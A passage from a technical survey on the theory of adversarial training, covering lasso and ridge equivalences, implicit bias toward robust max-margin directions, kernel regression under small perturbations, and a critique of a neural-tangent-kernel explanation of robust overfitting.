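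In some cases the strength is constant, and adversarial training reduces to the lasso. One such case is when all targets are positive, every input coordinate averages zero over the training set, and the weights are too small for any prediction to exceed its target. The errors are then all positive, and their average equals the average target whatever w is. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that under these conditions the adversarial solution is also a lasso solution for some μ, and that ℓ2 attacks correspond to ridge regression in the same way. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights over a range of budgets.

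The methods differ more when there are more weights than training examples. Many values of w then fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest value of a given norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Adversarial training reaches it at every perturbation budget up to a threshold, while ridge regression approaches it only as μ goes to zero.

Linear regression on a single training example shows how adversarial training differs from ridge regression. Suppose the input x has length one, its target is 1, and the attack is ℓ2 with radius ε. The best weight vector w is some multiple αx, and the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − α| + ε|α|. Between α = 0 and α = 1 this is a straight line with slope ε − 1. The minimum is therefore at α = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1, and at α = 0, where the model always predicts zero, for any ε above 1. Ridge regression gives α = 1/(1 +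 μ), which shrinks gradually as the penalty μ grows. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

So for ℓ2 attacks below the threshold, adversarial training has the same solution as standard training run for a long time from zero weights, because gradient descent on the squared loss also leads to the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Even a linear model can therefore behave as Fu and Wang claim very wide networks do. With ℓ∞ attacks, the solution is the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is generally different.

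To guarantee a small prediction error, the lasso needs a μ proportional to the noise level in the targets, which is usually unknown. The adversarial budget doesn't need this adjustment, because noisier targets produce larger errors and so a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound of the same order as the lasso's for a budget chosen without knowing the noise level. With Gaussian noise and enough data, this budget is above the interpolation threshold, so the attack is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the noise exactly.

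A kernel method is also a linear model, but in a space of features. It predicts ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is a possibly infinite list of features of x and the kernel is the inner product of two such lists. Attacks on x are hard to analyse because the features respond nonlinearly. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the features directly, by up to ε in norm. The worst loss is then

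(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the norm that kernel ridge regression penalises. This is an upper bound on the loss under any input attack that moves the features by no more than ε. The bound can be loose, since the attacker may choose features that no actual input has.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on Abalone, a regression dataset of shellfish measurements. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the test targets that the model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

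| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, budget 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attack, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training against feature attacks made the model much more robust to input attacks than ridge regression did, and a larger feature budget reduced clean accuracy but improved robustness to the strongest attack. Training against input attacks hardly helped. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise. If so, the last row reflects an imperfect solution of the min-max problem more than a weakness of the objective. They mention the NTK as a natural next application but did not try it.

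### The direction of the weights after long training

Under logistic loss, the weights may never converge. If the dataset is separable, meaning that some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly, then doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow forever, but the classifier depends only on their direction. In standard training, this direction converges to the max-margin direction, which puts the decision boundary as far as possible, in ℓ2 distance, from the nearest training example.

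Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out what an attack changes. If the budget is so large that no linear classifier gets every perturbed training example right, adversarial training has a single finite solution. It coincides with the solution of standard training plus an explicit norm penalty of some strength. With a smaller budget the adversarial loss tends to zero and the weights again grow for ever, but their direction tends to the robust max-margin direction, the w of length one that maximises

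the smallest value of y_i w·x_i − ε‖w‖₁ over the training examples

This is the ordinary max-margin direction for a dataset in which the whole cube of permitted perturbations replaces each example.

The gradient shows why this penalty still matters however large the weights grow. Each example moves w in the direction y_i x_i − ε · sign(w), by an amount that shrinks as the example's loss falls. The data term and the penalty term shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the penalty were a separate term in the loss, its gradient would keep its strength while the data term shrank, and the weights would eventually stop growing.

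For ℓ2 attacks, the penalty ε‖w‖₂ equals ε for every w of length one, so it doesn't affect which direction is best. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training then converges to the same direction as standard training, only at a different speed. If ε is just below the margin and tuned to the number of steps T, the misalignment with that direction shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/ln T for standard training. An attack therefore changes the direction a linear classifier converges to only if its norm differs from the one gradient descent already favours.

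For ℓ∞ attacks, the proof by Li and colleagues requires step sizes that are exponentially small in the square root of the number of input coordinates, far below anything used in practice. Feng and Paudice (2026) removed this restriction in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* by proving that gradient descent with any constant step size tends to the robust max-margin direction. They also proved that its distance from that direction after t steps is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, compared with the earlier bound of order 1/√(ln t).

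They also used a two-point dataset to show that the new rate is tight. The points are x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) and x₂ = (1/2, 1/2), both with label 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 1/4.

In standard training x₁ is the harder example, and the boundary is furthest from it when w points along x₁, in the direction (2, 1)/√5. The margins are then about 0.56 for x₁ and 0.67 for x₂.

For adversarial training, write w = (a, b) with neither weight negative. The attack subtracts (a + b)/4 from both margins:

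- x₁: a/2 + b/4 − (a + b)/4 = a/4
- x₂: a/2 + b/2 − (a + b)/4 = (a + b)/4

The smaller margin is a/4 when b is nonnegative and lower when b is negative, so the best direction of length one is (1, 0). The second coordinate doesn't help classify x₁ because the attacker can move it from 1/4 to 0. The adversarial direction is moderately more robust than the standard one. It classifies both examples correctly under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.5, compared with about 0.42 for the standard direction.

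The margin formulas also show why convergence is slow. Raising b still lowers the loss on x₂, so b keeps growing, but more and more slowly because x₂ already has the larger margin. For large t, a grows like 4 ln t and b like 4 ln ln t, so the ratio b/a shrinks only like (ln ln t)/(ln t). With a step size of 1, the direction is still about 18 degrees from (1, 0) after a thousand steps and about 12 degrees after a million. By comparison, the limits of standard and adversarial training are only 27 degrees apart.

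In this example, the effect of adversarial training persists indefinitely and becomes more pronounced with longer training. Fu and Wang, by contrast, derive a regularisation for very wide networks under squared loss that varies with training time and eventually vanishes. The two results are compatible because under squared loss the network can fit its targets exactly with finite weights, whereas here the weights never converge.

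The guarantee about the direction does not come with a useful guarantee about the loss. Feng and Paudice show that for any fixed dataset that stays separable under attack, the adversarial loss eventually falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. But for every sufficiently large T, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. On this dataset the loss also goes up infinitely often, while in standard training it eventually falls steadily.

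The dataset is extreme, with a single example that has one large coordinate and 16T⁴ tiny ones (1.6 billion for T = 100). The tiny coordinates are smaller than the budget ε, so the attack pushes their weights back towards zero. With a constant step size, these weights overshoot and keep oscillating, and their contributions to ε‖w‖₁ add up.

### When the optimiser favours the wrong norm

The robust max-margin direction involves both the ℓ1 norm, which comes from the attack, and the ℓ2 norm, which comes from gradient descent. Li and colleagues show that, for some η that depends on the budget, this direction minimises ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖₁ among all w that give every unperturbed training example a margin of at least 1.

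*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extends this to steepest descent, a family of methods that each measure the length of a step in a different norm. Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm, while coordinate descent uses the ℓ1 norm and so changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. In the limit of tiny steps, adversarial training leads to a minimum of the optimiser's norm plus a multiple of the attack's dual norm. On the dataset of Feng and Paudice, coordinate descent would tend to (1, 0) even without an attack, since that direction achieves the required margins with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

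It may seem that one should always choose the optimiser that matches the attack, but this depends on the data. Tsilivis and colleagues compared bounds on the robust test error for ℓ1 and ℓ2 solutions under ℓ∞ attacks:

- If only a few coordinates determine the true label, the ℓ1 norm is the better choice under attack. When the inputs themselves also have few non-zero coordinates, the two norms are about equally good without an attack, and ℓ2 solutions fall behind as the budget grows.
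- If many coordinates matter but each input has few non-zero ones, the ℓ2 norm is better even under attack.
- If both are dense, the bounds favour neither norm clearly.

Simulations with linear models mostly agreed with the bounds, but in the dense case the difference between gradient descent and coordinate descent was much larger than the bounds suggest. The two methods generalised about equally well in standard training. In adversarial training with few examples, their gaps between robust training and test accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points. The difference disappears again as the perturbation budget approaches the largest value that keeps the data separable, because all the methods then reach the same solution.

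How the model represents its weights can matter as much as the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight in w with a difference of two squares, u₊² − u₋², and ran ordinary gradient descent on u₊ and u₋. The model can represent the same functions as before, but gradient descent now favours a small ℓ1 norm in w. The proof shows only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising that norm. In simulations, this model generalised under attack much as models trained with coordinate descent did.

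There is no comparable theory for neural networks, only experiments. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on images of the handwritten digits 2 and 7, reached 100% robust training accuracy with both gradient descent and sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. Robust test accuracy was 4.1 points higher with sign descent, on average over three runs. Gradient descent also led to robust overfitting, which sign descent avoided.

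Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting may occur when the optimiser's implicit bias takes effect late in training and favours the wrong kind of solution. The experiment is compatible with this but does not test it directly. In convolutional networks, gradient descent generalised better than sign descent, so it is hard to predict from the attack's norm alone which optimiser will help a given network. The mixed results of Yan and colleagues across architectures also suggest this.

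### Kernel regression under small perturbations

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, keep the attack on the input and study what happens as it becomes small. They choose the function f that minimises

average over i of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of (y_i − f(x_i + δ))² ] + μ‖f‖²

For small ε the function is nearly linear within the budget, so the derivation for linear models applies with the gradient ∇f(x_i) in place of w. The worst loss on example i is about (|r_i| + ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₂)². In this limit f fits the training labels almost exactly, as the linear model does below its threshold. What remains to be minimised is approximately

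ε² · (average of ‖∇f(x_i)‖₂²) + μ‖f‖²

The solution f therefore depends on the ratio of μ to ε². If μ is much larger than ε² (but still much smaller than ε), the gradient term has little effect and f is close to the standard kernel interpolator, as it would be without an attack. If μ is much smaller than ε², f fits every training label and is almost flat at every training input. If μ is of the same order as ε², the solution lies between the two.

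A function that is flat at every training input resists small attacks there, but its value must still change from one label to the next, so it becomes steeper in between. If the true function is a straight line between two neighbouring inputs, a cubic that matches it at both inputs and is flat there has a maximum slope 1.5 times that of the line, and differs from the line everywhere between them except at the midpoint.

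Zhang and Li prove a general version of this for two inputs close together. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of f on the domain, which limits how much a small perturbation can change the output. If μ is too small, adversarial training raises both the Lipschitz constant and the mean squared error by more than 11% compared with standard kernel regression. With a suitable μ of order ε², it lowers both, presumably because a mild penalty reduces the steepest slopes without forcing the function into steps.

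They prove a similar result for a quadratic kernel. For general kernels and many random training inputs, they prove that too small a μ increases the Lipschitz constant, but they don't prove that some choice of μ makes adversarial training better than standard regression. All these results are for a fixed training set and a sufficiently small ε, so they may not apply to the values of ε used on images.

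The experiments support only part of this. On handwritten digits, Zhang and Li averaged the loss over random perturbations instead of taking the worst one, which has a very similar limit in their theory and is easier to compute. With 100 training pictures of the digits 2 and 7, standard regression had a test error of 0.215 and a Lipschitz constant of 5.8. Training on perturbed pictures reduced these to 0.160 and 3.3 at μ = 10⁻¹². Raising μ to 10⁻⁷ removed the benefit, as predicted. But lowering it to 10⁻¹⁴ left the test error at 0.162, well below that of standard regression, although the theory predicts that too small a penalty is worse than standard regression. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems. The predicted harm did appear on synthetic data.

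For actual adversarial training, they replaced the explicit penalty with early stopping. They ran gradient descent on 50 synthetic examples, always using the worst of a set of random perturbations, and report that long training led to overfitting, as measured by both test error and Lipschitz constant. Since stopping at time t acts roughly like a penalty of strength 1/t, longer training would lower a kernel model's effective penalty from well above ε² to well below it. Robust test accuracy would peak when the penalty is similar in size to ε², and fall as the function flattens at the training inputs and steepens between them.

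## How does adversarial training of a very wide network become a regulariser that changes with time?

Zhang and Li's theorems describe the function that minimises an objective, not the path that training takes towards it. Fu and Wang instead derive a formula for the output of a very wide network at each moment of adversarial training. It is the formula for standard training with the training time t replaced by a matrix Ξ(t), which depends on the attack.

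### An attack without a budget

A hard perturbation budget is awkward for a theory that treats both the attack and the training as continuous flows, so Fu and Wang drop it. At training time t, their attack starts at the training input x_i and climbs the loss for a fixed duration S:

dx/ds = η_i(t) · ∇x L(f_t(x), y_i), for s from 0 to S

The variable s measures time within a single attack, during which the network stays fixed at its state at training time t. The speed η_i(t) can differ between examples and change during training. A faster or longer attack is stronger, so the product η_i(t) · S plays the role of ε.

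For the squared loss ½(f_t(x) − y_i)², the gradient is the error times the slope of the network:

dx/ds = η_i(t) · (f_t(x) − y_i) · ∇x f_t(x)

An input with a large error therefore moves quickly, and one with zero error does not move. But PGD for an ℓ∞ budget follows only the sign of the gradient, so it moves an input with a tiny error as far as one with a large error.

By the chain rule, the output changes along the path of the attack as follows:

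df_t(x)/ds = η_i(t) · ‖∇x f_t(x)‖² · (f_t(x) − y_i)

The squared slope in this equation is a value of what Fu and Wang call the adversarial regularisation kernel (ARK):

ARK_t(x, x′) = ∇x f_t(x) · ∇x f_t(x′)

The ARK is defined like the NTK, but with gradients with respect to the input instead of the parameters. The NTK matters for every pair of training examples because they all share the same parameters, but only the values ARK_t(x, x) affect the attack, since perturbing one picture leaves the others unchanged. ARK_t(x, x) measures how steep the network is at x, and so how much an attacker gains by moving x a short distance.

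Suppose that the slope stays constant during the attack, and write κ_i for the ARK value at x_i. The error then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, like a debt with compound interest. If r_i(t) is the error on the original input, the error after the attack is

c_i(t) · r_i(t), where c_i(t) = exp(κ_i · η_i(t) · S)

With κ_i = 2 and η_i · S = 0.35, for example, the attack doubles the error.

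In the linear models of the previous section, an attack with a fixed budget added a constant to the size of the error, whereas this attack multiplies the error. A short calculation connects the two. The attack changes the output by (c_i − 1)|r_i| along a line of slope √κ_i, so it must have moved the input by (c_i − 1)|r_i|/√κ_i. Keeping this distance equal to an ℓ2 budget ε requires

c_i(t) = 1 + ε√κ_i / |r_i(t)|

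The error after the attack then has size |r_i| + ε√κ_i, as in the linear case. The flow can therefore match a fixed budget only if it gets stronger as the error shrinks. With κ_i = 2 and ε = 0.5, the factor c_i must be 1.7 when the error is 1, 8.1 when it is 0.1 and 72 when it is 0.01. If c_i stayed at 1.7, the perturbation would shrink with the error, from 0.5 to 0.05 and then to 0.005.

The theory requires η_i(t) to be a continuous function of time chosen in advance. A fixed budget doesn't fit, because the factor it requires depends on how training goes and diverges as the error approaches zero. Fu and Wang also test the theory using ordinary PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, which is a different attack from the one the theory describes.

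### Training the linearised network

Let x_i^adv be the perturbed version of x_i. Under gradient flow, adversarial training changes the output at any input x according to

df_t(x)/dt = − Σ_i Θ_t(x, x_i^adv) · (f_t(x_i^adv) − y_i)

Both the kernel and the error now use the perturbed input. The linearised model of Fu and Wang keeps the perturbed error but makes three replacements:

1. The NTK keeps the value it had before training.
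2. The kernel uses the original input x_i instead of x_i^adv.
3. The attack always follows ∇x f_0(x_i), the slope of the untrained network at the original input.

The third replacement changes the attack the most. A real attack targets weaknesses in the current network, so its direction changes as the network learns. In the linearised model, each training input can move only along one line, whose direction is fixed by the random initial weights. Training affects only how far and which way the input moves along that line.

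Fu and Wang motivate this replacement with an analogy. A wide network is nearly linear in its parameters during standard training, so it may also be nearly linear in small changes to its input. Their convergence theorem requires other conditions but does not depend on this analogy.

After these replacements, the training errors obey

dr/dt = − Θ C(t) r

where C(t) is the diagonal matrix of the factors c_i(t). Without an attack, every factor is 1 and the equation is the one for standard training. Gradient flow on the weighted loss ½ Σ c_i(t) r_i² leads to the same equation, if one treats the factors as given. Adversarial training of the linearised network is therefore standard training in which strongly attacked examples count for more.

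In a linear model, adversarial training could also lower its loss by reducing the model's slope. In Fu and Wang's model, the slope that the attack uses stays fixed during training, so the attack can affect only how quickly the network fits each example.

### The regularisation matrix

If the factors are constant, the errors at time t are e^(−ΘCt) r_0, by the same calculation as for standard training. For factors that vary, Fu and Wang divide the time from 0 to t into many short intervals and hold the attack strength constant within each. They solve the equation on every interval and then let the number of intervals go to infinity. The integral of the factors over time takes the place of Ct:

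Ξ(t) = the diagonal matrix with entries Ξ_i(t) = ∫₀ᵗ c_i(u) du

Their Theorem 3 gives the output of the linearised network under squared loss:

f_t^lin(x) = f_0(x) − Θ(x,X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ΘΞ(t))) (f_0(X) − y)

If every η_i is zero throughout training, every entry of Ξ(t) equals t, and the formula reduces to the standard one. Otherwise, one can think of Ξ_i(t) as the effective training time of example i. If the attack always doubles an example's error, that example's effective training time is 20 units after 10 units of actual time.

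The rough comparison between early stopping and ridge regression works here too, except that each example gets its own penalty, 1/Ξ_i(t), instead of a common 1/t. Averaged over random starting points, the corresponding ridge prediction is

Θ(x,X) (Θ + Ξ(t)⁻¹)⁻¹ y

The smaller the penalty on an example, the more closely the model must fit its label. An attack lowers the penalties faster than standard training would, and lowers them most for the examples it damages most. All the penalties decrease as training continues, and Fu and Wang explain robust overfitting by what happens when the penalties reach zero.

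Unequal factors also change the error patterns, so the attack can alter which combinations of errors shrink together as well as how fast they shrink. If the factors are constant over time, the patterns are the eigenvectors of ΘC instead of Θ.

### A two-point example

Suppose there are two training inputs with labels 1 and −1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, so

Θ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

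The network starts with an output of zero everywhere. A test input has kernel values of 0.8 with the first training input and 0.2 with the second. Multiplying this row by Θ⁻¹ gives (0.933, −0.267), so the test output is always

0.933 · (output at the first training input) − 0.267 · (output at the second)

Once the network fits both labels, this equals 1.2.

The labels (1, −1) form an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue 0.5, so in standard training both errors shrink as e^(−t/2) and the test output is 1.2(1 − e^(−t/2)). If the attack doubles both errors throughout training, the exponent doubles and the test output is 1.2(1 − e^(−t)).

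If the attack multiplies the first error by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, the matrix ΘC is [[4, 0.5], [2, 1]]. Its eigenvalues are about 4.30 and 0.70 instead of 1.5 and 0.5, and the test output is 1.2 − 0.6e^(−4.30t) − 0.6e^(−0.70t).

| Training time | Standard training | Both factors 2 | Factors 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
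| 5 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Limit | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With two equal factors of 2, the network reaches each output in half the time that standard training needs. The unequal factors make it fit the first label faster than standard training does and the second more slowly. At time 1, the network has fitted 88% of the first label and 27% of the second, whereas standard training has fitted 39% of both.

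Standard training also reaches a test output of 0.89, at a time of about 2.7, but by then it has fitted 74% of both labels, so the two networks have the same output at this test input but different outputs at the training inputs. At time 1, the ridge version gives test outputs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.73, which are lower than the values in the table but in the same order.

### Conditions for the approximation

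Theorem 3 concerns the linearised network, and two other theorems connect that network to a real one. The proofs are for a fully connected network with random initial weights. Fu and Wang say the theory can be extended to convolutional networks, and they include some in their experiments.

Theorem 1 says that the NTK and the ARK of an untrained network both converge to fixed functions of the inputs as the layers become infinitely wide. The limit of the NTK is the one that Jacot and colleagues found for standard training, so existing software can compute it. The limit of the ARK at an input x follows from a recursion over the layers:

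κ⁽¹⁾ = σ_W², and κ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ_W² · κ⁽ˡ⁾ · E[φ′(z)²]

Here σ_W² is the variance of the initial weights and φ is the activation function. The variable z is Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance as the values entering the activation function in layer l when the input is x.

Theorem 2 compares the real network, trained against the gradient-flow attack, with its linearisation. For any fixed training time T, the largest gap between their outputs at any time up to T converges to zero in probability as the widths go to infinity. The proof uses four assumptions:

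- The activation function is twice differentiable, and its first and second derivatives are bounded. This excludes ReLU, the function max(0, z), because of its kink at zero, although Fu and Wang use ReLU in their experiments.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs has a bounded total size, both over training up to time T and over each attack. The rate at which this gradient changes with training time, added up over an attack, is bounded too.
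- The attack speeds η_i(t) and their derivatives are continuous.
- The gradient of the loss changes at most in proportion to the change in the output, as it does for squared loss.

The bound on total size is an assumption about how training will go, so nobody can check it in advance from the architecture. Squared loss guarantees the corresponding condition in the standard setting, but Fu and Wang assume the bound for adversarial training. They note that similar assumptions are common in proofs about the NTK.

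The main difficulty in the proof is that the perturbed inputs move as the network trains. Fu and Wang first bound the speed of this movement with Grönwall's inequality, under which a quantity grows at most exponentially if its growth rate never exceeds a fixed multiple of its size. They then show that the weights, rescaled by the width, stay close to their initial values. Both kernels, even at perturbed inputs, therefore converge to their initial limits at the original inputs. This justifies the three replacements in the linearised model.

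The perturbations do not have to be small, because the theorem also takes the number of input coordinates, n_0, to infinity. The length of an input then grows like √n_0, while the length of the perturbation stays bounded in the proof. The perturbation therefore vanishes relative to the input, so it hardly affects the kernel's measure of similarity between two inputs.

The slope freezes for a similar reason, as the linear network f(x) = w·x/√n_0 illustrates. Its slope is w/√n_0, which has squared length of about σ_W² before training. Training on a fixed set of examples adds to w a combination of the inputs divided by √n_0, so the slope changes by a vector whose length is of order 1/√n_0. As n_0 grows, the learned part of the function becomes almost flat compared with the initial random part.

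This limit fits images poorly for two reasons. First, although 1/√n_0 is only about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the contributions of tens of thousands of training pictures can add up to a substantial change in slope. Second, an ℓ∞ attack that shifts every coordinate by ε produces a perturbation of length ε√n_0, which grows as fast as the picture's own length. The ℓ∞ budget would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√n_0 to keep the perturbation bounded.

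The time limit T is fixed before the width grows, so a longer run may need a wider network for the same accuracy. The bound in the proof grows doubly exponentially with T, though the actual gap may be far smaller.

*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the original theorem of Jacot and colleagues also holds only for a bounded training time. For standard training under squared loss, Lee and colleagues have a bound that covers all of training. Fu and Wang prove no such bound for adversarial training, so we cannot tell from their Theorem 2 alone how a network of any given width behaves as t goes to infinity.

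### ReLU networks take the standard path faster

These equations have two consequences that do not appear in Fu and Wang's paper. The first concerns ReLU networks, whose ARK is the same at every input in the infinite-width limit.

The derivative of ReLU is 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones. In the recursion, z is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever its variance, so E[φ′(z)²] is always 1/2. A network with L hidden layers therefore has

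κ = σ_W² · (σ_W²/2)^L

for every picture. A common choice is σ_W² = 2, which makes κ equal to 2 at any depth. Fu and Wang give the weights a standard deviation of 1.76, and κ then rises from about 7.4 with two hidden layers to about 159 with nine. An attack with η · S = 0.01 would multiply the errors by 1.08 in the shallower network and by 4.9 in the deeper one.

Now suppose that the attack speed η(t) is the same for all examples. Every factor c_i(t) then equals exp(κ · η(t) · S), and all the entries of Ξ(t) equal the same number:

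τ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(κ · η(u) · S) du

Inserting this into Theorem 3 gives the output of standard training at time τ(t). Adversarial training therefore takes the network through the same functions in the same order as standard training, but faster, as in the two-point example with both factors equal to 2. Its highest robust accuracy is the same as that of standard training and comes earlier.

The result extends to networks with several class scores, because the limiting ARK is the same for each score. It also extends partly to other activation functions. The variance of z depends on the input only through its length, so the ARK does too, and inputs of equal length have the same κ. If the lengths differ, a function that levels off for large values, such as tanh, makes κ smaller for longer inputs. The attack then has less effect on them, but an input's length is only weakly related to how close it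 lies to another class.

In an infinitely wide ReLU network, adversarial training can therefore lead to different functions only if the attack speeds differ between examples. The theory does not specify these speeds. An ℓ2 attack with a fixed budget would make them differ, since examples with small errors need higher speeds to move the full distance. Adv-NTK, Fu and Wang's training algorithm for infinitely wide networks, avoids choosing the speeds by fitting the entries of Ξ directly to held-out data.

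In a finite network, the initial slope varies from picture to picture, so equal speeds still give somewhat unequal factors. The faster clock follows from the infinite-width formula, and a real network may depart from it because of this variation and because its kernels change during training.

### When the relative strength of the attack changes

The other consequence concerns the last step in the proof of Theorem 3. On each short interval of length Δ, training multiplies the errors by e^(−ΘCΔ), using the value of C on that interval. The errors at time t are therefore r_0 multiplied by a product of these matrix exponentials. Fu and Wang replace this product with a single exponential whose exponent is the sum of their exponents.

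For numbers this is always correct. For matrices, e^A e^B equals e^(A+B) if AB = BA, but generally not otherwise. If C₁ and C₂ are the factors on two intervals, then ΘC₁ and ΘC₂ commute only if the ratio c_i/c_j is the same on both intervals for every pair of examples with a non-zero kernel value. So in general the formula is exact only when the factors keep fixed ratios over time. Constant factors do, as do equal factors that change together, so this restriction doesn't affect the table or the faster clock.

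The two-point example shows how large the discrepancy can be. Let the factors be 4 and 1 during the first half unit of time, and 1 and 4 during the second. Both entries of Ξ(1) are then 2.5, and the formula gives a test output of 0.86. The true output, found by solving the equation separately on each half, is 0.70. Swapping the two halves leaves the formula's output at 0.86 but changes the true output to 0.90.

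The order matters because training on one example moves the output at the other away from its label. After the first half of training, the remaining error on the first example is 0.25. Training then concentrates on the second example, whose label is −1. Because the two inputs share a kernel value of 0.5, this also lowers the output at the first input, and the error there rises to 0.48 by the end. Ξ(t) records only the total weight each example has received, not when it received it.

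The equation dr/dt = −ΘC(t)r remains correct, as does the rule that turns training errors into predictions:

f_t^lin(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x,X) Θ⁻¹ (r_t − r_0)

In general, there is no closed formula for r_t, so the equation has to be solved numerically. This would usually be necessary for an attack with a fixed budget, because its factors depend on errors that shrink at different rates. The final prediction does not depend on the faulty step, provided all the training errors reach zero. However, the step does affect the functions that the network passes through during training, and a peak in robust accuracy would have to occur among these.

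## Does this regularisation fade, and does its fading explain the fall in robust accuracy?

In the linearised model, the attack's effect on the network's outputs does fade. Once every training error has reached zero, the output at any input x is

f(x) = f_0(x) − Θ(x,X) Θ⁻¹ (f_0(X) − y)

Standard training ends at the same function, which does not depend on the attack. Fu and Wang call this convergence AT degeneration and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting. The convergence result is sound and holds more widely than they claim. But it depends on simplifications that remove much of what adversarial training does to a real network, and the explanation of robust overfitting based on it fits the measurements badly.

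### The argument for degeneration

In Theorem 3 the attack enters the output only through the matrix e^(−ΘΞ(t)), so Fu and Wang ask what happens to this matrix as t grows. They write a(t) for the largest entry of Ξ(t) and A(t) for Ξ(t)/a(t), whose diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1. Then

e^(−ΘΞ(t)) = A(t)^(−1/2) · exp(−a(t) · A(t)^(1/2) Θ A(t)^(1/2)) · A(t)^(1/2)

Let H be the limit of the symmetric matrix A(t)^(1/2) Θ A(t)^(1/2). If all eigenvalues of H are positive and a(t) grows without bound, the exponent goes to minus infinity along every eigenvector. The exponential then vanishes, so only the standard solution remains.

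Fu and Wang assume both conditions, but the growth of a(t) needs no assumption. An attack never shrinks an error, so every factor c_i(t) is at least 1 and every entry of Ξ(t) is at least t. They justify the condition on H by assuming that the perturbations are small.

They describe Ξ(t) as gradually fading away, which is a little misleading because its entries grow for ever while their influence on the output fades. In the two-point example of the previous section, the test outputs of the three training methods differ widely at time 1 but are close together by time 5.

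Fu and Wang also use the argument to explain early stopping, which they say helps because it preserves the Ξ(t) produced by adversarial training. This explanation is incomplete because the argument covers only where training ends. Robust accuracy falls only if the end point is fragile and training passes through more robust functions before reaching it. An intermediate Ξ(t) is also not special to adversarial training, since standard training stopped at time t has such a matrix too, with t in every diagonal entry.

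### Strong attacks do not prevent it

In an appendix, Fu and Wang make an exception for large perturbations. If the attack damages some examples far more than others, the entries of Ξ(t) can grow at very different rates. Some entries of A(t) then tend to zero, and so does at least one eigenvalue of A(t)^(1/2) Θ A(t)^(1/2). They conclude that the exponential no longer vanishes and that adversarial training ends at a different solution from standard training.

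A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the linearised model has no such exception. Start from the equation for the training errors, dr/dt = −ΘC(t)r, and follow the quantity

V = rᵀ Θ⁻¹ r

V is positive unless every error is zero. Differentiating it cancels Θ against Θ⁻¹:

dV/dt = −2 rᵀ C(t) r

Since no factor in C(t) is below 1, rᵀC(t)r is at least rᵀr. That in turn is at least λV, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ. So dV/dt ≤ −2λV, and therefore

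V(t) ≤ e^(−2λt) V(0)

All the errors go to zero, however strong the attack and however unevenly it affects the examples. The guaranteed rate is the same as for standard training. The calculation requires λ to be positive, as does any formula that contains Θ⁻¹. It does not merge matrix exponentials, so the problem with the order of training from the previous section does not affect it.

The appendix's mistake is to take a limit too early. Suppose that in the two-point example the attack multiplies the first error by e^t and leaves the second unchanged. At time 10, the entries of Ξ are about 22,025 and 10. Dividing both by the larger gives 1 and 0.00045, and the second tends to zero as training continues. But the exponent multiplies it by a(t) again, which restores the 10. The smaller eigenvalue of ΘΞ(10) is about 7.5, so the formula leaves only about 0.06% of the slower error pattern. H has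 a zero eigenvalue, but a(t) is unbounded, and here the corresponding eigenvalue of ΘΞ(t) goes to infinity.

Attacking one example very hard can even help the network fit the other. With constant factors of 100 and 1, the slower pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.748, compared with 0.5 in standard training. Increasing the factor of 100 to a million brings the rate only to 0.75.

### How fragile is the standard solution?

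Degeneration would explain a loss of robustness only if the standard solution is fragile. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves something close to this for regression with noisy labels. The inputs are spread over a cube of fixed dimension, and each label is the value of a true function plus noise. An attacker may move an input by up to r in ℓ2 distance. The adversarial risk is the largest squared gap between the prediction at any point the attacker can reach and the true value at the original input, averaged over test inputs and training sets.

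This risk diverges for a network in the kernel regime that fits every noisy label. This is partly because the network returns the noisy label at each training input, so an attacker who can reach several training inputs can pick the one with the worst label. More data puts more training inputs within reach.

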